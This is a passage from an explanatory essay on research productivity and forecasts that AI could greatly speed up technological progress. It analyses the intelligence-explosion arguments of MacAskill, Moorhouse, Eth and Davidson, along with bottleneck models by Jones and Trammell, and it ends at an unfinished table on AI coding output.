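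The papers also disagree less than their titles suggest. According to Bloom and colleagues, research productivity in the whole economy fell by a factor of 41 between the 1930s and the 2000s, but only by a factor of 1.7 between the 1980s and the 2000s. Most of the fall therefore came before or near the beginning of the period Fort and colleagues study. Their results are good evidence against a steep decline in the ability to produce patentable ideas since the late 1970s, but they don't show whether ideas were easier to find in 1935.

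### The burden of knowledge

Research might get harder because people have to learn more before they can add anything new. The economist Benjamin Jones called this the burden of knowledge in a 2009 paper. As Bloom and colleagues summarise his evidence, inventors were getting older when they first patented, and research teams were growing.

Researchers can cope with the burden by studying longer or by specialising. Specialists learn a smaller part of the field and rely on colleagues for the rest, so teams get larger. In the patent codes that Youn and colleagues studied, new combinations increasingly stay within one broad class of technology, which fits this account.

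In a technology tree, the burden would appear as longer chains of prerequisites. The thermionic diode, for example, depends on glass blowing, the Geissler tube and the discovery of the electron. If an inventor had to master every earlier step, and each took a year to learn, each step added to the chain would delay the inventor's first invention by a year.

But greater depth doesn't always mean there is more to learn. An engineer can use a diode without knowing how to blow glass, and a programmer doesn't need to know semiconductor physics. Textbooks also condense decades of confused work into a few chapters. The burden of learning grows only if new prerequisites accumulate faster than people find ways to simplify or safely ignore them.

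Longer training alone would explain little of the fall in research productivity. Researchers who started work at 30 instead of 25 and retired at 65 would lose five years out of forty, or one eighth of a career. Larger teams could matter far more, because if four people now do what one used to do, output per person falls to a quarter. Even together, these changes fall well short of a 41-fold decline. Jones's model connects the burden of knowledge to economic growth, but as Fort and colleagues point out, he doesn't link age and team size to total output in the data.

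Larger teams may also have other causes. *Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (2025) suggests that some of the growth in author lists comes from gift authorship, the practice of naming people who contributed little. This affects Jones's patent data less, because naming the wrong inventors can put an American patent at risk.

### Innovations per head

The physicist Jonathan Huebner looked for a decline in the number of inventions after noticing that promised advances were not arriving on time, according to Arthur Magazine's *Entering a dark age of innovation* (2005). He took 7,200 innovations from a reference book, *The History of Science and Technology*, and divided the number in each period by world population. The rate peaked in 1873 and then fell.

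In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005), Huebner fitted a curve with an upper limit, much as Modis did with his milestones. He concluded that technology had reached 85 per cent of its economic limit, and would reach 90 per cent in 2018 and 95 per cent in 2038. Nobody can observe the limit directly, so nobody can check the 2018 forecast.

His second series was American patents per head. According to Reason (2005), it peaked in 1915, had halved by 1985, and was back to 75 per cent of the peak by 1999. That 50 per cent rise in 14 years is hard to reconcile with a technology reaching its limit, although part of the rise reflects changes in patent law.

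The futurist John Smart replied that much innovation had moved inside machines, where people no longer notice it as separate inventions. His argument has some merit, since a phone or a car contains thousands of improvements that no reference book lists. But it is hard to test because it relies on innovations that nobody counts.

A simpler problem is that Huebner divided the number of innovations by world population, which more than tripled between 1900 and 1990. Innovations per year could therefore have tripled without raising his rate, and many of the additional people lived in countries that did little research. His figures could show that invention failed to keep pace with population, but not that it slowed down.

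*Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run* (Buera, Kornejew and colleagues, 2026) gives a different picture, based on a much larger count. It uses language models to extract 54,079 innovations up to 1999 from English Wikipedia. Innovations per person rose enormously over the very long run and kept rising in the United States throughout the twentieth century, but they stagnated in Britain after the Industrial Revolution and in Germany after the 1930s.

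Both sources are biased. The editor of a printed book has limited space and must become more selective as inventions multiply, which would produce a decline like Huebner's. Wikipedia has no such limit, and its volunteers probably know recent technology best, which would exaggerate the rise. The contrast between countries in the newer data is more reliable than either worldwide trend because it compares places within the same period.

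### Papers and patents that change direction less

A fall in quality could also go unnoticed in a simple count. In a 2023 paper in *Nature*, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk measured how far papers and patents displace the work they build on. Their index, called CD, looks at which works later authors cite over the next five years:

CD = (f − b)/(f + b + r)

Here f is the number of later works that cite the paper but none of its references, b is the number that cite both, and r is the number that cite only the references. If six later works cite only the paper, two cite both and twelve cite only the references, CD is (6 − 2)/20, or 0.2. A score of 1 means later authors stopped citing the older work, and −1 means they always cited it alongside the new paper.

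Between 1945 and 2010, the average score fell from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to 0 in the physical sciences. Patent scores fell similarly from 1980 to 2010.

Holst and colleagues objected that much of this decline comes from faulty records. If a database has no references for a paper, b and r are both zero, so the paper scores 1 as soon as anyone cites it. Missing references are more common for older papers, which makes the past look more disruptive than it was. They checked 100 papers recorded as having no references and found that 93 had some.

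Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, reply that their critics used a worse database. The database behind the original study of papers contained 48 of those 100 papers and had the references for 45 of them. The original study had left out the other three because two were not in English and one wasn't a research article. They also found that a fifth of the critics' sample wasn't research but items such as editorials, obituaries, 456 *For Dummies* guides and several Dr. Seuss books, which don't normally cite anything.

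They repeated the analysis with their critics' adjustment for works without references. The average score of papers still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010, close to the difference between an average paper and one that won a Nobel Prize. When they left those works out of the critics' data, the average paper still dropped by 15.5 percentile points.

This counters the claim that the whole decline is an error, but it also weakens the original finding more than Park and colleagues acknowledge. A fall of 0.082 is less than a quarter of the original fall in the physical sciences and about a sixth of that in the social sciences. Some of the difference comes from other adjustments for changing citation habits. Papers have probably become less disruptive, but by much less than the 2023 graphs suggested.

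Park and colleagues add that nearly 100 studies have found a decline, some of which measured it by the wording of papers or the displacement of firms instead of by citations. Not all of these studies are independent. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), an inventory of this literature, includes an earlier patent study that Funk co-wrote using the same index. The exceptions are more informative. Disruptiveness has risen in AI and fetal surgery, for example. Both are young or fast-changing fields, in which a newcomer has less to learn before reaching the frontier, so they fit the burden-of-knowledge explanation better than they fit a general decline in originality.

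### More inventions from less productive research

The yearly number of inventions can rise while research productivity falls, because it also depends on how many researchers there are. Suppose 100 researchers make one invention each per year. If their number grows to 5,000 while each becomes 90 per cent less productive, they make 500 inventions a year. A timeline or technology tree would show the fivefold acceleration, but not that each invention now takes ten times as much work.

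Park, Leahey and Funk (2023) found a similar pattern in disruptive papers. The number of highly disruptive works per year stayed nearly constant while the total number of papers grew enormously, so the disruptive share fell. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) describes at least five ways of measuring research productivity and finds that these measures do not rise and fall together. For instance, publications have multiplied over the past century, while measures of breakthroughs have flattened.

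Research effort has grown because more researchers have been trained and new countries have been drawn into research. The 2019 appendix by Bloom and colleagues shows that the number of researchers in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, grew 3.4-fold between 1981 and 2015. With China and Russia included, the number nearly doubled between 1994 and 2015, growing about 3 per cent a year. The number of researchers can't keep growing this much faster than the population indefinitely.

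Once the share of people in research stops rising, research effort can grow only as fast as the population. If population grows by 0.5 per cent a year, with λ at 1 and β at 3, technology eventually improves by about 0.17 per cent a year and takes about 400 years to double. With the values Kremer derived, it improves by 1 per cent a year and doubles in about 70 years. Both calculations assume that only people do research.

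## The argument that AI could fit a century of progress into a decade

If AI systems can do research, the amount of research no longer depends on how many people are born and trained. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse argue that this would probably bring a hundred years of technological progress in less than ten. They claim that AI labour is growing far faster than human labour and will eventually match the work of all human researchers. After that, they think, research effort would grow fast enough to speed up progress at least tenfold, even though ideas are getting harder to find.

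To illustrate a tenfold speedup, they imagine the century after 1925 happening in ten years. Astronauts land on the Moon in mid-1929, and about 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first atomic test. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum, even though people think no faster than before.

The idea is older than the paper. In his 2023 article for Our World in Data, Roser wrote that changes now spread over decades might happen within a year if AI helped to drive innovation. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, forecast in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI would let biologists make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He calls this the "compressed 21st century". Roser offers no calculation and Amodei's figure is a judgement about biology alone, whereas MacAskill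 and Moorhouse give enough numbers for others to check their reasoning.

### How fast AI labour is growing

The paper, published by the research organisation Forethought, starts from an estimate that AI's cognitive labour is growing 25-fold each year. This figure comes from two trends. First, the price of running a model of a given quality is falling roughly tenfold each year, so the same computers can run ten times as many copies each year. In late 2022, GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens, the pieces of words that a language model reads and writes. Less than three years later, a faster model with a better score on a broad test of knowledge cost about $0.04. Second, the computing power that AI companies have for running models is growing about 2.5-fold each year. Multiplying the two rates gives 25.

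MacAskill and Moorhouse back this up with trends in training. The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given performance by a factor of three a year. Together, these amount to more than a tenfold gain each year. They assume that a tenfold gain in training makes models of a given ability ten times cheaper to run. But one of their footnotes supports a weaker link for language models, with a fourfold gain in training only halving the running cost. If so, AI labour would grow about eightfold a year. Prices are better evidence for 25-fold growth, although they also reflect cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins.

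The paper describes AI labour as growing 600 times faster than human research effort, based on yearly increases of 2,400 per cent and about 4 per cent. AI labour doubles about every two and a half months and human research effort every 18 years, so the ratio of their doubling times is closer to 80. The gap would still be very large if AI labour grew only eightfold a year, doubling every four months.

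These trends can't continue indefinitely. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the largest training runs can grow another 10,000-fold before they reach limits such as the supply of electricity, probably within a decade. The web version of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that developers may already be seeing smaller gains from scaling up the initial stage of training.

The paper therefore includes a conservative scenario for the decade after AI matches human researchers. In it, training runs have stopped growing, and gains in efficiency and in computing power for running models are about 30 per cent slower than today. AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold over the decade. In the aggressive scenario, it keeps growing 25-fold a year.

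The figure of 25 refers to the number of copies of a model whose ability stays fixed. If no model can carry out a research project, running 25 times as many copies may not help much. So the growth rate matters mainly once AI can do most of what researchers do.

### Whether AI will match human researchers

MacAskill and Moorhouse define parity as the point at which AI adds as much to research as doubling the number of human researchers would. About ten million people do research today. A population of 100,000 expert-level AI researchers would reach ten million in 17 months if it grew 25-fold a year, or in just under three years if it grew fivefold a year. They think AI will probably reach parity within two decades, and possibly within a few years.

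Their evidence is mostly AI's performance on tests. GPT-4 did little better than guessing on a set of PhD-level science questions, and 18 months later the best models outperformed experts. They acknowledge that such tests consist of well-defined problems with quick feedback, while real researchers have to choose what to work on and may wait days for an experiment to finish. The length of tasks that AI can complete is more relevant. When they wrote in 2025, that length was doubling about every seven months. If the trend continued, AI would be able to do many month-long tasks within three to six years.

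The trend has since become faster and harder to measure. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task it can complete with a 50 per cent success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes and estimated that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, though a correction in March lowered recent values by up to 20 per cent. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) put the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's current tasks.

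A working month is about 170 hours, so a horizon of 16 hours has to double between three and four times to reach that length. That would take two years at the old pace. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for a stricter horizon that requires 80 per cent success. At that rate, it would take a little over a year. The 2025 forecast therefore looks on schedule or too cautious. But a model that succeeds half the time on a self-contained task is still some way from replacing a researcher.

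Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, shows steadier progress. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, an undated Epoch analysis, finds that the best score rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before. GPT-5 had the leading score of 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 (Epoch AI, *GPT-6 Astra*, September 2026). That is a rise of about 16 points a year, close to Epoch's trend of 14 or 15 since 2024. Progress therefore sped up once and has since continued at a fairly constant rate.

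Neither measure tests the claim that AI labour grows 25-fold a year. An extra point on Epoch's index doesn't correspond to a fixed gain in research, and METR's horizon measures the length of tasks AI can do, not how many researchers it could replace. Both measures do show that models have kept improving quickly since the paper appeared, which the argument depends on.

### From research effort to technological progress

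MacAskill and Moorhouse use the idea production function to estimate how much progress research effort produces. They set λ, which captures the loss from researchers working in parallel, to 0.75, and β, which captures how much harder new ideas become to find, to 2.4. With research effort growing by 4 per cent a year, technology improves by 1.25 per cent a year. A century of progress means a hundred years at that rate, which raises the level of technology about 3.5-fold.

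Progress speeds up tenfold when S^λ is ten times as large, so effort S has to rise by a factor of 10^(1/λ). That is 22 if λ is 0.75, 100 if λ is 0.5, and 10,000 if λ is 0.25. Effort also has to rise because progress gets harder. Keeping progress steady over an ordinary century would take 4 per cent growth in effort a year, which adds up to a 50-fold increase. A compressed century ends at the same level of technology, so it needs the same 50-fold increase. With λ at 0.75, effort has to end up about 1,100 times as high as it started. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a minimum of about 600, and later use a round figure of 1,000.

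The last three columns of the table come from solving their equation for a decade in which effort grows at a steady rate from today's level. Every row uses the same ratio of λ to β because historical growth rates reveal little more than that ratio.

| λ | Rise in effort for an immediate tenfold speed-up | Years of progress in a decade if effort doubles yearly | If effort grows fivefold yearly | If effort grows 25-fold yearly |
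|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 102 | 310 | 695 |
| 0.75 | 22 | 81 | 279 | 658 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 51 | 218 | 585 |
| 0.25 | 10,000 | 24 | 86 | 368 |

With λ at 0.75 and fivefold growth, the decade brings about 280 years of progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse report slightly more than 300 for the same case. Most of the progress comes late. The first two years bring only seven or eight years' worth, so people living through them might reasonably think the forecast was failing. A full century of progress is complete after about five and a half years.

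The conclusion depends less on λ than on how fast AI effort grows. Even with λ at 0.25, fivefold annual growth in effort gives 86 years of progress in a decade. If effort only doubles each year, the decade brings less than a century of progress for every value of λ below 1 in the table.

The equation may be the weakest part of the argument. Economists fitted it to a period in which research effort rose a little over twentyfold, but the conservative scenario applies it to a ten-million-fold rise. The data don't show that the same exponent holds over such a range. It might not if, for example, researchers do the most easily divided work first and eventually have almost nothing left to do in parallel.

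A footnote in the paper, which credits the point to the economist Phil Trammell, tests this with a different formula:

growth rate of A = θ · ln(S)

Here θ is a constant, and each tenfold rise in effort adds the same amount to the growth rate instead of multiplying it. The footnote leaves out rising difficulty and sets the units so that a small increase in effort has the same effect as before. A ten-million-fold rise then increases the growth rate about 13-fold. Effort reaches that level only at the end of the decade, so the average speed-up is about sevenfold, or 70 years of progress in the decade. Adding rising difficulty would lower that further. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that their case is no longer clear under this formula.

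The argument also allows for slow experiments and scarce equipment by assuming that ten times more effort is needed than the equation requires. The factor of ten is a guess, and it helps only if extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments.

Another difficulty is that the paper uses "progress" very broadly, for scientific and intellectual advances as well as new machines, while the equation describes total factor productivity. The paper argues that progress in mathematics and computer science could make up for none at all in medicine. But a hundred years of mathematics in ten years would compress discovery and still might not do much for what people can buy or how long they live. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge in another footnote that average progress across fields doesn't translate directly into productivity, because a sector that becomes very efficient can shrink as a share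 of the economy.

### When software improves itself

So far, factors other than AI's own progress have set how fast AI research effort grows. If AI systems did AI research, improving them would also increase the research effort. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson ask whether this loop could speed up without more computer chips. They use "software" to mean everything apart from the hardware, including algorithms, training data and the tools built around a model.

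They explain the loop with an imaginary AI system that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same computers can run two such systems. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, two systems need three months to write the next six papers, and four systems need four and a half months to write the 18 after that. Progress slows down even though the number of AI researchers keeps doubling. If each doubling instead takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then about 1.1, and the total never exceeds eight months.

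What matters is a quantity called r, the number of times software doubles when the cumulative amount of research doubles. A doubling of software means that the same hardware produces twice as much useful thinking. Each doubling then takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. In the notation of the idea production function, r is λ/β, so the condition is that λ exceeds β.

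Suppose the first doubling takes a month. If r is 3, the next takes 19 days and the one after that 12, and the formula reaches infinity in less than three months. If r is 1.1, reaching infinity takes about 16 months. If r is 0.7, progress slows because each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last, but software still improves about 30-fold in the first year. Eth and Davidson think this may be similar to the current yearly gain in AI capacity from software, hardware and spending combined.

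To estimate r, they compare how quickly software has improved with how quickly the number of researchers has grown. The table gives the central estimates they take from Epoch.

| Field | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning by trial and error, efficiency in use of data | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |

Four of the five estimates are above 1, but they are uncertain. The range for image recognition, which Eth and Davidson consider the most relevant of these fields, is 0.8 to 2.4. That estimate also measures the efficiency of training a system, whereas the loop in their example depends on the efficiency of running one.

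An r above 1 is not unusual for a single technology. Bloom and colleagues' figures imply a β of 0.2 for computer chips, which corresponds to an r of 5 if λ is 1. Davidson's estimate for graphics chips is also about 5. For the whole economy, the same method gives about 0.3. The argument therefore depends on software being more like chips than like technology in general.

Forethought's best guess for r is between 1 and 4. This is higher than most of the measured values because Eth and Davidson multiply by up to two for improvements made after training, and by up to two again for new abilities that efficiency figures miss. They then lower the range to between 0.5 and 2 because researchers made all the past gains while their computing power was growing. With fixed hardware, there might be too few experiments to find better algorithms. These adjustments are reasonable, but nobody has measured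 them. The final range is centred on 1 in proportional terms, so MacAskill and Moorhouse's "roughly even chance" that the loop would accelerate is a fair reading of it.

Training time could also slow the loop, since the largest models take months to train. Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use part of each gain in efficiency to shorten training. If training became 30 times as efficient, for example, they could cut runs to a third of their length and still get the benefit of a tenfold increase in computing power.

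Any such loop must eventually level off, but nobody knows where. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that language models learn about 100,000 times less efficiently than people, which would leave much room for improvement. They compare a rough estimate of the computation a person uses to learn over a lifetime with the computation used to train a future model that they imagine reaching human ability. If developers reach that ability with a much smaller model, there is less room for improvement than they suggest.

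### Loops that run through several fields

Software research could also speed up other fields, whose results then help software. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) model a network of research fields that raise one another's productivity. In one of their simulations, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years.

A simple version with two fields, software and hardware, shows how so little automation elsewhere can matter. The amount of AI labour is the efficiency of the software multiplied by the amount of computing power, so progress in either field increases it. Let f be the share of research that AI does in a field, and assume that a 1 per cent increase in AI labour raises research effort there by f per cent. In the long run it then improves software by f·r per cent and hardware by its own f·r per cent. Both improvements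 add to AI labour, so the loop accelerates if

f(software) · r(software) + f(hardware) · r(hardware) > 1

If r is 0.8 for software, fully automating software research isn't enough on its own. But if r is 5 for hardware, automating 5 per cent of hardware research adds 0.25, which brings the total to 1.05. In this version, the two loops can accelerate together even though each would slow down alone.

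The result depends heavily on the assumption about the remaining 95 per cent of hardware research. In the formula, a growing supply of AI labour keeps raising output even though the number of people doing the rest stays the same. If instead every human task has to be completed before a project can advance, automating 5 per cent of the work speeds it up by about 5 per cent once, and the loop gains almost nothing. The formula also assumes that chips with a better design are running in data centres immediately. The actual delay between design and deployment will affect when any singularity arrives and whether the model's speed is believable.

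MacAskill and Moorhouse describe an even wider loop through manufacturing, in which robots build factories that make more robots. In their example, automated factories can reproduce themselves in two years, and owners use three quarters of them for this, so the total doubles every two and a half years. They estimate that a $100,000 robot could pay for itself in under six months by doing the work of five people on $50,000 salaries. That probably holds only for the first robots, because wages for such work would fall as robots became common. Even so, this wider loop would restore the feedback in Kremer's model, with machines in place of extra people.

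### What depends on the historical curve

Some forecasts of rapid progress rely heavily on past acceleration. Kurzweil's estimate of how much progress the twenty-first century would bring would lose most of its support if his milestones did not show a real acceleration. The year in which Roodman's curve for world output reaches infinity depends on past acceleration in the same way. Roser's forecast relies less on history. His timeline shows that the pace of change has shifted before, but he expects it to shift again because AI could do some of the innovating.

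MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument doesn't depend on technological progress having accelerated in the past. Their baseline is steady exponential growth of 1.25 per cent a year, and the speed-up comes entirely from a change in the number of researchers. Their result would be the same even if the acceleration in every milestone list were an illusion produced by fading memory. Eth and Davidson's condition likewise depends on r in software research, not on the time between early milestones such as fire and farming.

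Their arguments use history in another way, because λ, β and r all come from past research. The equation already includes falling research productivity, so the fact that ideas are getting harder to find is not enough to refute them. A critic would have to show that the difficulty will rise faster than it has so far, that returns to extra effort drop off at very large scales, or that AI can't replace enough of what researchers do.

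If one of those objections is correct, the argument fails regardless of the historical trend. Even if technology has accelerated for ten thousand years, AI might not speed it up because experiments take too long.

### Forecasters who expect slower change

Forecasts of when AI will reach human level vary widely. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites the forecasting site Metaculus, where the typical forecast in February 2025 put the first general AI system in mid-2030. In July 2026, Metaculus listed the date as October 2032. Forecasters had pushed the date back by more than two years while AI scores were rising quickly.

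*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports much later dates. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If it arrives by then, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for people with strong forecasting records. To meet the definition, an AI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, so AI might match human researchers years earlier. The institute says recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

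A late date for human-level AI would delay the compressed decade but wouldn't rule it out. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked AI researchers to judge an argument about what would follow, in which AI does nearly all research and makes technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. This is very close to MacAskill and Moorhouse's claim. The median respondent put the chance that the argument is broadly correct at 41 to 60 per cent.

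Respondents to the same survey estimated the chance of a dramatic speed-up in technology after machines reach human level. The median estimate was 20 per cent within two years and 80 per cent within thirty. Most respondents therefore seem to have thought a speed-up likely eventually, but not immediately. These medians had hardly changed since 2016, although AI had changed enormously, so they probably reflect general attitudes to the argument more than evidence about how quickly research responds to extra effort.

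## What would limit the speed of AI-driven research

The case for a century of progress in a decade rests on how much research effort AI could supply. But some research steps take a certain amount of time however many researchers there are, and many can't start until an earlier step has finished. The slowest chain of dependent steps in a technology tree, called its critical path, sets the shortest possible time for completing the tree.

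Let f be the share of the time on that path that nobody can shorten, and s the number of times faster everything else becomes. What used to take a century then takes

years = 100 · (f + (1 − f)/s)

If 10 per cent of a century's research time goes to steps that AI can't speed up, and AI makes the rest 100 times faster, the fixed steps still take ten years and the rest takes just under one, so the century shrinks to about 11 years. If the fixed share is 30 per cent, the century shrinks only to about 31 years.

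| Share of time that is fixed | Years if the rest is 10 times faster | Years if the rest is 100 times faster | Years if the rest is instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 5% | 14.5 | 6 | 5 |
| 10% | 19 | 11 | 10 |
| 30% | 37 | 31 | 30 |

If AI speeds up most research work 100-fold, a century of progress fits into a decade only if the work it can't speed up makes up about 9 per cent or less of the original research time. With a 20-fold speed-up, the limit is about 5 per cent. Computer scientists call this relation Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it speeds up.

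AI can also change which path is slowest. A machine might need a new alloy and a new coating, developed in parallel. The alloy takes 12 years, ten for design and two for furnace tests. The coating takes eight, one for design and seven for exposure to the weather. At first, the alloy determines when the machine is ready. If AI makes design 100 times faster, the alloy takes 2.1 years, but the coating still takes about seven. An estimate based only on today's slowest path can be far too optimistic.

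### Steps that are hard to shorten

Researchers have to wait for physical processes, most clearly when they study living things. A breeder who crosses two apple trees waits several years for the seedlings to bear fruit, and a biologist who studies ageing in mice waits two years or more for the mice to grow old. A trial of whether a cancer drug improves five-year survival takes at least five years. Construction takes time too. Engineers usually test the strength of concrete 28 days after pouring it, and physicists can't collect data from an accelerator until it is built.

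Less of this time is fixed than it seems, because a long trial also includes months or years of recruiting patients and preparing documents, which AI could shorten. In 2020, companies went from the genetic sequence of a new coronavirus to an authorised vaccine in under eleven months, when most vaccines had taken years. They ran stages in parallel that they would normally have run in sequence. But the virus was also spreading fast enough for trials to show within months whether the vaccines worked. With a rare disease, they would have had to wait much longer for enough people to fall ill.

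### How much the remaining tasks hold back the rest

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models how a research budget turns into progress when machines do some of the tasks. Jones is the economist who described the burden of knowledge. In his model the effect of AI depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how good it is at them, and how strongly the other tasks hold progress back. Leaving out some constants,

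rate of progress = (average of r^θ)^(1/θ)

where r is the output at each task and θ sets the strength of the bottlenecks. If θ is 1, this is an ordinary average, and an enormous gain at one task raises the total enormously. If θ is −1, it is a harmonic mean, which low values dominate. With two equally important tasks that both start at 1, an infinite improvement in one of them raises the harmonic mean only to 2. Jones cites estimates for hundreds of scientific and technological fields, in which the median θ is about −1.

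For his main example he takes θ as −1 and assumes that machines account for a third of research spending at the start. If AI becomes infinitely good at everything it does, the speed-up is

1/(⅔ρ)²

where ρ is the share of today's human tasks that people still have to do. If AI takes over none of those tasks and only the existing machines become perfect, progress speeds up 2.25-fold. If it takes over a quarter of them, progress speeds up fourfold, and if it takes over 90 per cent, 225-fold. A tenfold speed-up requires AI to take over about half.

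The 225-fold figure assumes that money can speed up the tasks AI doesn't do. When AI does 90 per cent of the human tasks, the remaining tasks are those that used to take up a fifteenth of the budget. Once everything else is practically free, they get the whole budget, so researchers can do 15 times as much of them. The other factor of 15 comes from the automated tasks no longer delaying the research. Money can buy more interviews with patients, but it can't shorten five years of follow-up to four months. If money can't speed up any of the remaining tasks, the speed-up falls to 15-fold, and AI has to take over about 85 per cent of human tasks for a tenfold speed-up.

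Jones supports his low value of θ with an example from his own field. Inverting the matrix for one large regression by hand would take him a lifetime, and his computer does it in a minute, yet economists' understanding of the economy has not advanced thousands of times faster. This is good evidence that a huge gain at one task can have a modest effect on overall progress, but it shows little about what happens when AI takes over most tasks at once.

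Much then depends on how fast AI reduces the share of research tasks that only people can do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes a scenario in which AI becomes far more productive at the tasks it has automated, but this share shrinks too slowly. The tasks left to people make up a growing part of the cost of research and eventually limit its speed.

Jones adds that the economy also has bottlenecks. If AI speeds up software tenfold but medicine and construction only slightly, the slow sectors will have more influence on overall growth. A much smaller acceleration would still matter, he notes. If productivity grew by 2.6 per cent a year instead of 1.8, living standards after 150 years would be about 50 times today's.

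### How many researchers can work at once

Even if AI can do every task, there may be a limit to how many AI researchers can usefully work at once. The idea production function has no such limit. With λ at 0.75, the ten-million-fold rise in effort in MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario would make progress about 180,000 times faster before allowing for rising difficulty, so a century of progress would take five hours.

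Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that adding research effort is unlikely to speed up progress without limit. He imagines engineers trying to lower the cost of making robots in a factory. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably in several rounds. In his model, published by Epoch AI, usable research effort is limited by either the effort available or the technology for dividing up work and combining the results, whichever is scarcer. This technology includes software that coordinates teams of AI agents, and simulators that let engineers test many changes to a factory at once.

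What happens after AI automates research then depends on how fast this technology improves:

- If it improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the limit makes no difference. Progress explodes whenever the standard model implies that it would.
- If it improves more slowly than research effort but faster than technology in general, progress still explodes, but later.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once, but growth doesn't keep accelerating.

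Past growth rates can't show which case applies, because research effort has never grown fast enough to test the limit. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem and measuring when extra agents start to duplicate one another's work. He expects AI researchers to be easier to coordinate than people, since they can share code and notes instantly and don't need years of training. That would greatly raise the limit but not remove it. He still thinks automating research will probably produce a technological explosion.

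The speed of AI-driven research also depends on how long each pass through the loop takes. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if this time rapidly approaches zero. If developers always need at least a month to design, train and test the next model, they can complete the loop at most twelve times a year. Progress could still be faster than exponential if the improvement factor grew with each model, but it would not reach infinity at a finite date.

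### Ways around a slow step

Researchers can sometimes replace a slow test with a simulation. This works best for systems they already understand well, such as the airflow over a wing. Biology is harder to simulate. For example, a drug can fit its target perfectly and still harm the liver. The AI system AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins extremely well, but in Jones's view this hasn't made drug development as a whole much faster.

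Better design and more parallel experiments can reduce the number of rounds. Suppose a chemist is looking for the right dose on a scale with 1,024 steps, where each test takes a month and shows whether the dose was too high or too low. Halving the range each time takes ten tests and ten months. Running 31 tests at once divides the range into 32 parts, so the search takes two rounds, or two months. Running 1,023 tests at once takes one month, the shortest possible time, but uses about a hundred times as many tests as halving. The method also requires the chemist to know in advance which doses to try, so it doesn't help when a result raises a question nobody had thought of.

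AI could also find a route around a blocked branch, since many links in a technology tree are not strict prerequisites. If a new battery material takes years to test, for example, engineers may get the same range from a lighter car. This argument is stronger for broad goals than for narrow ones. There may be many ways to make transport cheaper, but every new drug has to be tested on people who have the disease or may get it.

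These replies make it likely that the fixed share is smaller than today's practices suggest, but they don't show that it is below a tenth. The share surely differs between fields.

### Much more code and slightly more software

Software should be one of the easiest fields to speed up, since nobody has to grow or build anything physical. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before it takes effect.

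Among developers with at least three active months, pull requests rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3, a factor of 2.09. AI caused only part of this increase. When He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of coworkers in the same months, their main estimate was that AI multiplied output by 1.46. They consider the company an unusually favourable case because it did not limit spending on AI tools.

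Review was the slow step. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so the number per reviewer doubled. The share reviewed by a human fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and AI tools took over much of the checking. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, which is mildly reassuring, but this measure misses many kinds of defect.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured how far such gains reach. The study covered more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched each developer who adopted AI tools with a similar one from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from those that complete lines of code to agents that work on their own.

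| Measure of output | Level after adopting AI, compared with no AI |
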